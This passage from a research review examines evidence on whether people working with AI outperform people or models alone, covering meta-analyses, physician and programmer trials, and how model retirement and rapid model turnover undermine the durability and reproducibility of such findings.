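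The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose between options or gave a number (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text, the combination slightly outperformed the better of the two (g = 0.19). With only 34 results from creation tasks, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that AI can fill in. But in one experiment, people's own summaries scored 5.8 out of 7, while AI summaries that people had edited scored 5.5.

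Relative ability made a larger difference. Combining people with AI produced a gain when the people were better (g = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute this to people who are good at a task also knowing better when to trust the AI.

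### The same comparison with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their analysis for generative AI, which includes image generators as well as language models. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

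As in the earlier finding, then, a person with an assistant still does worse on average than the better of the two alone. The loss looks larger than before, but the difference between the two analyses is 0.12, plus or minus about 0.23, so it could be zero. Removing eight unusual experiments also shrinks the newer figure to −0.20.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the −0.35 comes from a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. An agent from a different model family checked a small sample of 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

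Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This may be only because explanations led them to agree more often with a stronger AI, as in the early experiments.

### How a better model can reverse the result

A combination can stop beating the model even if people use its advice exactly as before. Suppose that people keep right advice 90% of the time and repair wrong advice, by replacing it with a right answer, 40% of the time. Their accuracy with the model is then:

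accuracy together = (model's accuracy × share of right advice kept) + (model's error rate × share of wrong advice repaired)

This is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% with a model that is right 70% of the time, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85% with one that is right 90% of the time. The table assumes that people score 65% alone.

| Model alone | Person with the model | Better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
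| 40% | 60% | 65% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 99% |

An experimenter who tested the 70% model would report synergy, and one who tested the 90% model would report a loss. But people treat both models' advice the same way, and they are more accurate with the better model.

The crossing point is where the errors that people repair exactly balance the right answers that they spoil. If a is the model's accuracy, that means (1 − a) × 0.4 = a × 0.1, so:

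a = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%

In this example, the combination beats the person alone only if the model is right more than 50% of the time. The combination therefore beats both the person and the model only if the model's accuracy is between 50% and 80%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar range from a more general mathematical model, and shows that the range narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's.

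The same reasoning applies to an average across many studies. In the 2024 analysis, the AI was better than people in 249 of the 370 results. The average effect was −0.54 in those results and 0.46 in the rest. Weighting these averages by their shares gives 0.67 × −0.54 + 0.33 × 0.46, or about −0.21, close to the overall figure. If the AI had been better in 90% of the results, the same subgroup averages would give −0.44. The average loss can therefore double as models improve, even if people get no worse at using them.

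### Would people treat a better model the same way?

The calculation assumes that both rates stay fixed, which is unlikely. People who learn that a model is usually right may keep more of its right answers, but they may check less and so repair fewer of its errors. The crossing point would rise from 80% to about 91% if they kept 98% of right advice and repaired 20% of wrong advice, but would fall to 67% if they kept 95% and repaired only 10%.

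Improving a model also changes which errors remain. If a new model fixes the mistakes that people used to notice, the remaining ones will be harder to correct, even for someone who checks just as carefully. A model that accurately indicates how uncertain each answer is could make errors easier to correct by directing people to the answers most worth checking.

The calculation also counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. Suppose a model makes ten errors per 100 cases, nine that each do one unit of harm and one that does 20. A doctor who always catches the worst error but adds six minor ones would lower accuracy from 90% to 85% while reducing total harm from 29 units to 15.

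### When people can question the model

The formula treats advice as fixed, but an assistant's answer depends on what the user asks. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, had people answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning by talking to a language model. The model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict how accurate people would be with it.

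In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed answers from 667 of these people. On average, people alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. When people worked with the models, the 32-point gap between the two models shrank to about six points. With the fixed rates in the example above, it would have shrunk only to 16 points.

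People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself, which they could not have done by copying its answers. One possible reason is that someone who notices a mistake in the second line of a calculation can ask the model to redo it from there.

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiments, in which people saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people alone. This suggests that conversation helps people recover from a model's errors. However, the two sets of experiments used different questions, participants and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only cause of the difference.

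The synergy with GPT-4o is compatible with the average loss in the 2026 meta-analysis. GPT-4o got 29% of these questions wrong, so people had many errors to correct. With a current model, they would probably have far fewer. Riedl and Weidmann also estimate that when people with GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the model's advice had usually been correct. More accurate advice would not prevent the errors people make despite correct advice.

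### Two trials with physicians

Two randomised trials of diagnosis seem to disagree about whether a language model helps doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave US physicians written cases based on real patients. Half the physicians could use only their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

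*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the other trial, run by the team in Pakistan that later planted errors in GPT-4o's advice. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes almost the same scoring scheme.

| | Goh and colleagues | Trial in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 60, of whom 58 finished |
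| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Training in the trial | None | 20 hours for both groups |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with usual resources | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model as well | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference, in points | 2 (−4 to 8) | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |
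| Model alone | 92% (median) | About 83% |

Every doctor in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had the training, as did every doctor in the team's later trial, so the result doesn't show how much the training contributed to the larger benefit. The paper nevertheless presents the result as a reason to teach doctors about AI.

The two trials also differed in country, model and time limit. Most of the difference in benefit comes from how doctors did without a model, since those groups scored more than 30 points apart, while the groups with a model scored within five points of each other. Different graders marked the two trials, so these comparisons are rough.

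Doctors in Pakistan gained more partly because they started lower, but they also closed a larger share of the gap between their scores and the model's. In the US, the model alone scored 16 points more than doctors who had only their usual resources, and access to it raised doctors' scores by about 2 points. In Pakistan, the gap was 39 points, and access raised scores by about 27.5 points, or 70% of the gap. Training may have helped doctors use more of what the model offered. Doctors who were less sure of their own diagnoses may also have accepted its answers more readily, with or without training.

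The US doctors may have gained so little because they wrote poor prompts, as Goh and colleagues suggest. Of the 50, 29 had never used ChatGPT or used it less than once a month. The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* stresses that the trial tested neither explanation, and that its confidence interval still allows for a modest benefit.

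GPT-4 did help physicians with a different kind of task, deciding on tests and treatment. In a trial of 92 physicians, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, those with GPT-4 made significantly better decisions than those with only their usual resources. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to receive training, access to the model, both or neither.

### Was the model really better alone?

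In both trials, doctors with a model scored lower than the model alone, by 11.5 points in Pakistan (interval 5.5 to 17.5). But the models had human help. In the US trial, clinicians had already examined the patients and selected the relevant facts, and a researcher gave GPT-4 a prompt that the team had refined over several attempts. So although the comparison shows that the doctors could have used GPT-4 better, it doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced them on a ward.

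Although doctors did worse on average, LUMS, the Lahore university that led the Pakistani trial, reports that they outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases. These cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seems to have missed. Some of the doctors' wins could be due to chance, since scores vary from case to case. To benefit from the rest, a hospital would need to know in advance which cases to give to the doctor.

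Comparisons across generations of models are harder to interpret. On cases about managing patients' care, epocrates, a medical reference service, reports median scores of 34% for doctors with their usual resources, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 89% for a later model alone. No doctor in that comparison used the later model, so we can't tell whether a doctor would raise or lower its score.

Pooled results from clinical trials do not yet answer this question. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only two studies whose overall diagnostic and management scores they could combine. Access to a model raised scores by 4.9 points on average, but they estimated that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −32 to 41 points.

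### Combining people and models in other ways

In all these trials, a person received a model's advice and decided what to do with it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better, even by the stricter standard, when each handled different parts of the work. This finding is tentative because they did not correct for the many characteristics they tested. In one image-classification experiment in their 2024 analysis, for example, an AI classified the pictures on which it was estimated to be more reliable than a person and passed the rest to a person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

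Another option is to collect separate answers and pool them. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone, because the two tended to make different errors (Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*).

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and each of two doctors 80%, with independent errors. A majority vote is then right about 93% of the time, although both doctors are less accurate than the model. This gain depends on the doctors answering before they see the model's answer, because their votes can't correct mistakes they have adopted from it.

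## How quickly do findings go out of date as models are replaced?

A study of a language model can go out of date in three ways. Researchers can lose access to the model, newer models can outperform it, or the study's conclusion can stop being true. Any of these can happen without the others. The US trial in which GPT-4 barely helped doctors will remain an accurate record of late 2023 even when nobody can run GPT-4 any more. A model can also stay available while its users get so much better at prompting it that early results no longer apply.

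### Losing access to the model

Companies that sell access to models regularly withdraw old ones. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often this affects medical research. They used GPT-4o to identify the models named in about 61,000 abstracts published between 2022 and March 2026, then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common. Of 8,931 mentions, 2.9% involved a model that was already retired when the paper appeared, and 42% involved one that was retired by then or due to be retired within two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available for 16 months, and a third of the papers that used it came out after its retirement.

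The 42% covers all models, including those that anyone can download and run, which have no retirement date. Among commercial models with trackable versions, the share is about 54%. It will probably rise, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted models without an announced retirement date as safe from retirement. One of these was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 but still offered to programmers. Researchers could still send it questions but couldn't repeat an experiment in which people used it in ChatGPT.

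Researchers can also lose access to models within weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how consistently models analyse the structure of a prompt, using one company's servers. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026, and by 17 August the company had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main results. Sarkar could still recheck much of the analysis, but only because the study had saved 293 raw outputs. The eight were open models, so other people may still run copies of them.

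Researchers can repeat some experiments on people using only a model's saved outputs. For example, the experiments with Theta and PaLM 2 used replies prepared in advance, which anyone who has the texts can show to new participants. Repeating an experiment with live conversations requires the model itself, because new participants will ask new questions.

Developers can also change a model without renaming it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how access to a language model affects people's performance. One had seen a model begin to refuse many more requests after the team started designing its experiment. If such an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions of the model. If it reaches only some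 participants, it can create a difference between groups that is unrelated to what the researchers wanted to test.

Keeping old models running would not solve the whole problem. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run. The researchers could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five, although two seemed partly reproducible.

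### Falling behind newer models

Scientists often stop using a model long before they lose access to it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them. Of those papers, 22,504 had used a model as a research tool, for example to classify documents. "Time to peak" is the time from a model's release to its greatest annual use. "Lifespan" is how long annual use stays at or above half of that peak.

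With each later year of release, the time until a model's use peaked was 27% shorter and its lifespan was 23% shorter. At this rate, a model released three years after another would have less than half its lifespan (0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.46). Use of models from 2019 peaked after about four years, compared with two years for models from 2022 and one and a half for models from 2023.

Recent models have been tracked for less time, which could create a false trend. A model from 2023 could be included only if its use had peaked by the end of 2025, and its curve rests on at most three annual counts. But only five of the 62 models had no usable peak, and the trend weakened only modestly when Trišović left out the models with the shortest records. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than the exact percentages.

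Recruiting for, running and publishing experiments with people takes time, so the model may already be old when the results appear. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) checked 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post without waiting for a journal. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the models already had a successor from the same company. Only seven studies specified a precise model version, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests with a newer model.

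These figures can't be generalised to the whole field. Iacono chose the studies by hand, with help from GPT-5.6, and nobody independently checked the selection or coding. All 40 included an OpenAI model, which may partly reflect how the search worked. The ages may also be too low, because Iacono counted from the newest model in a study even if most of the work used an older one.

In *Frontier Lag*, a preregistered study, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found the same problem in a much larger sample. They compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

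The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers didn't give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may be more careful to use recent models, so the true figure for all papers could lie between the two.

Testing a model that lags behind the best one matters less in some research on people. A study of how the public relies on ChatGPT should test the version most people use, which may be a cheaper one. The problem arises when researchers present a conclusion about that version as a conclusion about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" rather than the models tested. Neither they nor Iacono reran any of the studies, so the audits don't show how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model.

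### A result that changed within a year

The best evidence that a conclusion can expire quickly comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI.

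*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025. The experiment used the same basic procedure with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a programming task largely on their own. Ten of the original programmers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Negative numbers in the table mean tasks took less time with AI.

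| | First experiment | Second, returning programmers | Second, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Data from | February to June 2025 | August 2025 onward | August 2025 onward |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result clearly shows that AI saved time. However, the estimate did change between experiments. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first experiment, and 0.82 times as long for the returning programmers in the second, a fall of 31% (0.82/1.19 = 0.69). A rough calculation from the published intervals puts this fall between about 5% and 50%, so the estimate probably changed by more than sampling chance would explain. But six of the original 16 programmers did not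 return, and they may have differed from the ten who did.

The first interval, from +2% to +39%, applied only to early 2025 and not to the next generation of tools. The later estimate of −18% lies far outside it. A reader who took the interval as a range for "the effect of AI on programmers" would have been wrong within months, even if the experiment was sound.

Newer models are the most obvious of several possible explanations for the change. The programmers had more practice with AI by the second experiment, and they may have chosen different tasks. Results also vary between trials for unidentified reasons. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how far repeated trials might differ if they varied as much as trials in medicine and economics do. Its 95% range for a new trial runs from −55% to +193%, even with no progress in AI. Two trials by the same organisation with some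 of the same people should differ less than that, but the range is still a good reason not to attribute the whole 31% to better models.

METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. But METR (2026) regards the new data as only very weak evidence of how much more, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI.

### The disappearing comparison group

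Some programmers declined to join the second experiment because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these. The lower pay probably made all this worse, although METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

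Suppose AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of a programmer's 100 tasks and by 50% on the other 30, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 18.5%. If the programmer withholds 20 of those 30 tasks from the experiment, the average saving on the remaining 80 is only 10.6%. If AI then improves so much that the programmer withholds all 30, the experiment will find a saving of only 5%, even though AI has become more useful.

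A later analysis of METR's data, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), supports this concern. Before the random assignment, the programmers had predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The analysis estimates that AI sped up work by 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected to save substantial time, compared with 6% overall. If the tasks they withheld from the experiment were mostly of this kind, the experiment underestimated the benefit. We can't tell by how much, because nobody measured those tasks.

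The time records had also become less reliable. A programmer who starts an agent and works on something else while it runs may finish both jobs sooner, even if each appears to take longer. Some programmers also produced different work with AI, such as more documentation or tests, so the output was no longer the same in the two conditions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed programmers up, but calls this type of trial "now unreliable".

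Paskov and colleagues heard similar concerns from researchers in other fields. In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't get the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can open an AI assistant. If some of the control group do so secretly, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect shrinks. Participants who never use AI themselves can also learn from colleagues who have it.

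Researchers can still include a comparison group without AI when people have less reason to object. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a trial in which the institute randomly assigned 500 people to work with or without a language model. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did tasks that the researchers had set. Giving up AI for an experiment like this is a much smaller sacrifice than giving it up for half of one's real work.

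Even if people agree to work without AI, the comparison no longer measures what it did. The pilots who used a paper checklist in 1992 were working in a familiar way. A programmer who has used agents every day for a year may be out of practice at working alone, and could be slower without AI than before they first used it. The AI would then look more useful than it would in a comparison with people who had never depended on it. The tasks that programmers kept back would bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and a single trial can't separate the two effects.

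The loss of comparison groups without AI matters most for questions about whether people do better or worse with an assistant than alone, including the untested question of omission errors. Experiments that change only the label on advice, the length of an explanation or the warmth of a chatbot don't need such a group, so they will be easier to repeat.

### METR's later measurements

In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by an average of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. They made the 2025 estimate from memory. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group studied, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

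The 2025 figure covers roughly the time when the first experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed. Someone might take longer with AI but produce better software. Nobody assigned the respondents to work with or without AI, though, so the survey can't show whether their estimates are right.

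METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that compared two models with each other, so it didn't need a group without AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

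The pilot measured how much more a newer model helps people than an older one does, not how much either helps compared with working alone, so the result would be the same whether Opus 4.6 had doubled people's speed or halved it. The pilot also covers only one task, on which the researchers could measure progress precisely. Repeating it will require access to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic may eventually retire.

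METR has also studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic without running a trial. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used internal data, surveys and interviews, and that its estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

### Do findings about people last longer?

Iacono proposes that claims about what current models can do go out of date fastest, along with claims about how a particular product behaves, such as which requests it refuses. In Iacono's ranking, claims about patterns of error vary more in how long they last, and claims about people and institutions often last longest. Nobody has validated this ranking, but it can be compared with the evidence.

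OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems on a test of fixing real software, and that GPT-5 solved 74.9%. The set-ups differed, so the change of model may not account for the whole gain, but a statement that AI fails at most such problems would have needed revision after GPT-5.

Specific errors can disappear just as quickly. A newer model may get the Toyota 4Runner's measurements right, and then the question that Spatharioti and colleagues used would no longer show how people handle wrong answers. But newer models can still make other, equally convincing mistakes, so a researcher could find a new question that the model gets wrong and test whether people follow up on the answer any more often.

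For findings about people, the record is mixed.

| Finding | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on programmers' time | +19% (early 2025) | −18% for returning programmers (from August 2025) |
| Politeness toward a computer tutor | d = 1.6 (1994) | d = −0.03 (2022) |
| Increase in wrong decisions after wrong advice | 50 points with an electronic checklist (1992) | 46 points with a GPT-3.5 search tool (2025) |
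| Person with AI compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 (experiments from 2020 to 2023) | g = −0.35 (generative AI, 2026 analysis) |

The last two findings kept the same direction through large changes in technology, but their sizes are harder to compare because the tasks changed too. The two results that changed most were the ones where researchers most closely repeated the original procedure. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the other findings would stay the same size if the studies were repeated exactly.

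The programmers' result changed within a year even though it is about people, partly because the time a task takes depends directly on what the AI can do. Whether a person with a model beats the model alone also depends on what the model can do, so a more accurate model can reverse that result even if people treat its advice exactly as before. Results like these should go out of date almost as fast as claims about capability.

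People can also reduce the effect of changing the model. In the conversations that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, the gap between strong and weak models shrank sharply once people worked with them, and in the New York events experiment the choice of model made no significant difference. These comparisons tested different models at about the same time and with similar users, so they don't show what happens as users gain experience.

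Other findings depend more on how people read and judge text. If readers believe long explanations more than short ones, a new model should make little difference as long as its explanations look much the same. The finding could still go out of date if readers learned from experience that length is a poor guide to accuracy. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a complete beginner might gain little from AI at first but succeed with it after six months of practice, so a result could change even if the model stayed the same.

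Design changes can also make findings outdated. Assistants became warmer between 2023 and 2025, so a finding about attachment to a typical assistant could stop being accurate even if people still respond to any given level of warmth as they did before.

Two measurements also can't show how fast a response changed. If politeness toward a desktop computer really declined between 1994 and 2022, it might have faded gradually or disappeared by 1996. Nobody repeated the procedure often enough in between to tell.

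## How can a study be built to outlast the model it used?

Researchers can't stop a company from retiring a model, but they can design a study so that more of the result still applies afterwards. Each way of doing this costs money or makes the study less precise or less realistic.

### Varying a property instead of comparing products

Suppose an experiment finds that people follow wrong advice from assistant A more often than from assistant B. Once both assistants are gone, the result is of little use, because they differed in accuracy, tone, length and much else, and nobody knows which difference mattered. If the experiment instead shows that people follow wrong advice more often when the same assistant sounds more confident, readers can check how confident a new assistant sounds and predict its effect. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth by degrees in this way. *Tailored to you* (2026) varied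 personalisation over repeated daily sessions and tested whether its effects changed from one session to the next.

The largest example is a set of three experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The 76,977 UK adults who took part rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Those in the treatment groups discussed the issue with one of 19 models told to change their minds. The researchers randomly varied the model's strategy. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

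They also found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. Unlike that comparison alone, the result about factual claims gives a basis for predicting how far the next version will move opinions, because anyone can count the claims in a new model's replies.

However, changing one property often changes others. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Researchers therefore have to measure the replies to confirm that the intended property changed and to see what else did.

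*Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) suggests that researchers can keep their work relevant by framing it around interaction design or user behaviour. This framing helps only if the study's design supports the broader claim. For example, a comparison of two products isn't evidence about confidence or warmth just because the abstract describes it that way.

### Treating models as a sample

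A language model in an experiment is one of its materials, and psychologists have the same problem with other materials, such as photographs and stories. If an experiment on reactions to older people uses one photograph of an older man, participants may be reacting to that man's expression instead of his age. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warned that using too few examples can leave researchers unsure what they have measured. *The generalizability crisis* argues more broadly that psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample from a population but rarely treat materials, tasks or research sites that way, although they mean to generalise across those too.

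Suppose that the true effect of confident wording, measured as Cohen's d, varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppose also that the sampling error, the uncertainty from having a limited number of participants, is 0.05. That requires about 1,600 people in two equal groups. The 95% margin around the average effect across models is then:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.15² ÷ number of models + 0.05²)

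With one model, this is 1.96 × √(0.0225 + 0.0025), or 0.31. With the same 1,600 people divided among five models, it is 1.96 × √(0.0045 + 0.0025), or 0.16. Each model's result becomes less precise, but the extra errors largely cancel out in the average.

The last column of the table gives the margin for predicting the true effect in one new model. This margin is wider because that model may differ from the average.

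| Models tested | Participants in total | Margin for the average across models | Margin for one new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

A study of one model with 1,600 participants would normally report a margin of error of 0.10, which is correct for that model but about three times too narrow for models in general. Recruiting more people would hardly reduce the uncertainty about models in general. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same limit for experiments with few stimuli, where even an infinite number of participants can't raise the chance of detecting an effect above a certain level.

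Testing more models doesn't help much to predict the next one, because the margin can't fall below 0.29 while the models differ this much for unknown reasons. If a measurable property such as warmth explained three quarters of the variance between models, the remaining standard deviation would be 0.075 and the lowest possible margin would be 0.15. Researchers therefore gain most by testing several models and measuring the properties that might explain their differences.

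The calculation assumes we know how much the models vary, but researchers have to estimate this from the few models they test. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated six models as a sample and warned that six give a very imprecise estimate of the variation. With five models, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty would widen the margin for the average from 0.16 to about 0.23.

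It also assumes that the five models are a fair sample. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that researchers don't have to draw their materials strictly at random, as long as they could have chosen others. But a researcher in 2026 could not have chosen a model from 2028. If the effect grew by 0.1 a year as companies changed their models, the average would rise by 0.2 in two years, more than the margin of 0.16. Five models from the same company may also be so similar that they provide little more information than one or two.

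In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn and two colleagues (2025) propose that researchers choose stimuli to make sure that the intended cause produces the effect. They reject the usual reason for using many stimuli, which is to match the effect size of stimuli the researchers didn't test. Hackenburg and colleagues' results illustrate why this matters for choosing models. They trained a range of open models for conversation in the same way, and found that a tenfold increase in scale (the computing power used in training) added 1.8 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.9). A varied sample of commercial models could therefore have hidden the effect of scale, but researchers need such a sample to find out how persuasive the assistants on the market are.

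### Fixed versions and open models

A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model that researchers can name exactly. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that GPT-4o had three snapshots, so the name "GPT-4o" alone doesn't identify which one a researcher tested. They cite work in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% in how well they recognised prime numbers.

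Angermeir and colleagues repeated a software engineering study in which a prompting technique had improved summaries of computer code. This time, the technique made the summaries worse for two of the three programming languages. They suspected that they had used a newer version of GPT-3.5 that needed different prompts, but they couldn't check because the original paper hadn't specified its version.

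Snapshots don't last forever either. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists several snapshots dated March 2025 with a shutdown date of 23 July 2026, about 16 months later.

A study can lose its model partway through. In Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, 120 students described programming problems to OpenAI's Codex, which turned the descriptions into code. During the experiment in 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex within a week. After public concern, it postponed the withdrawal until early 2024, so the researchers were able to finish with the same model. Otherwise they would have had to stop early or give the remaining students a different one. They now advise others to use open models, whose files anyone can download and run.

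A downloaded model stays the same, and Michaelov and colleagues recommend keeping a copy in case the publisher changes or removes the original. The main cost is the computing equipment needed to run it. Even with a saved copy, the same settings may not produce identical replies, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), because tiny rounding differences can change which word the model produces. This matters less in experiments on live conversation, where participants' messages differ anyway and researchers compare averages over many of them.

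### When people use something else

The strongest reason not to use a fixed or open model is that the public may not use it. ChatGPT combines a model with hidden instructions, web search, memory and filters, all of which can affect what people do. A snapshot can also remain available after the public stops using it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept it available to programmers. An experiment with GPT-5.1 that summer could have been perfectly repeatable and still have tested a model that was no longer in ChatGPT.

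Results from open models also may not carry over to commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a method that generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points of persuasion with open models but only about 0.6 with commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, so there was less to choose from.

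A fixed model is therefore better for studying the effects of warmth or confidence, while the live product is better for studying how ChatGPT affects its users this year. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could study a commercial product as a whole if its version were stable, but they do not accept that researchers could then tell which part of the product caused a result.

With enough money, researchers can test both an open model and the live product. Of 1,600 participants, 1,200 might use the open model and 400 the live product, with the same tasks on the same dates. The margin of error for the difference between the two effects would be about 0.23, so the study could detect a large difference but not a small one.

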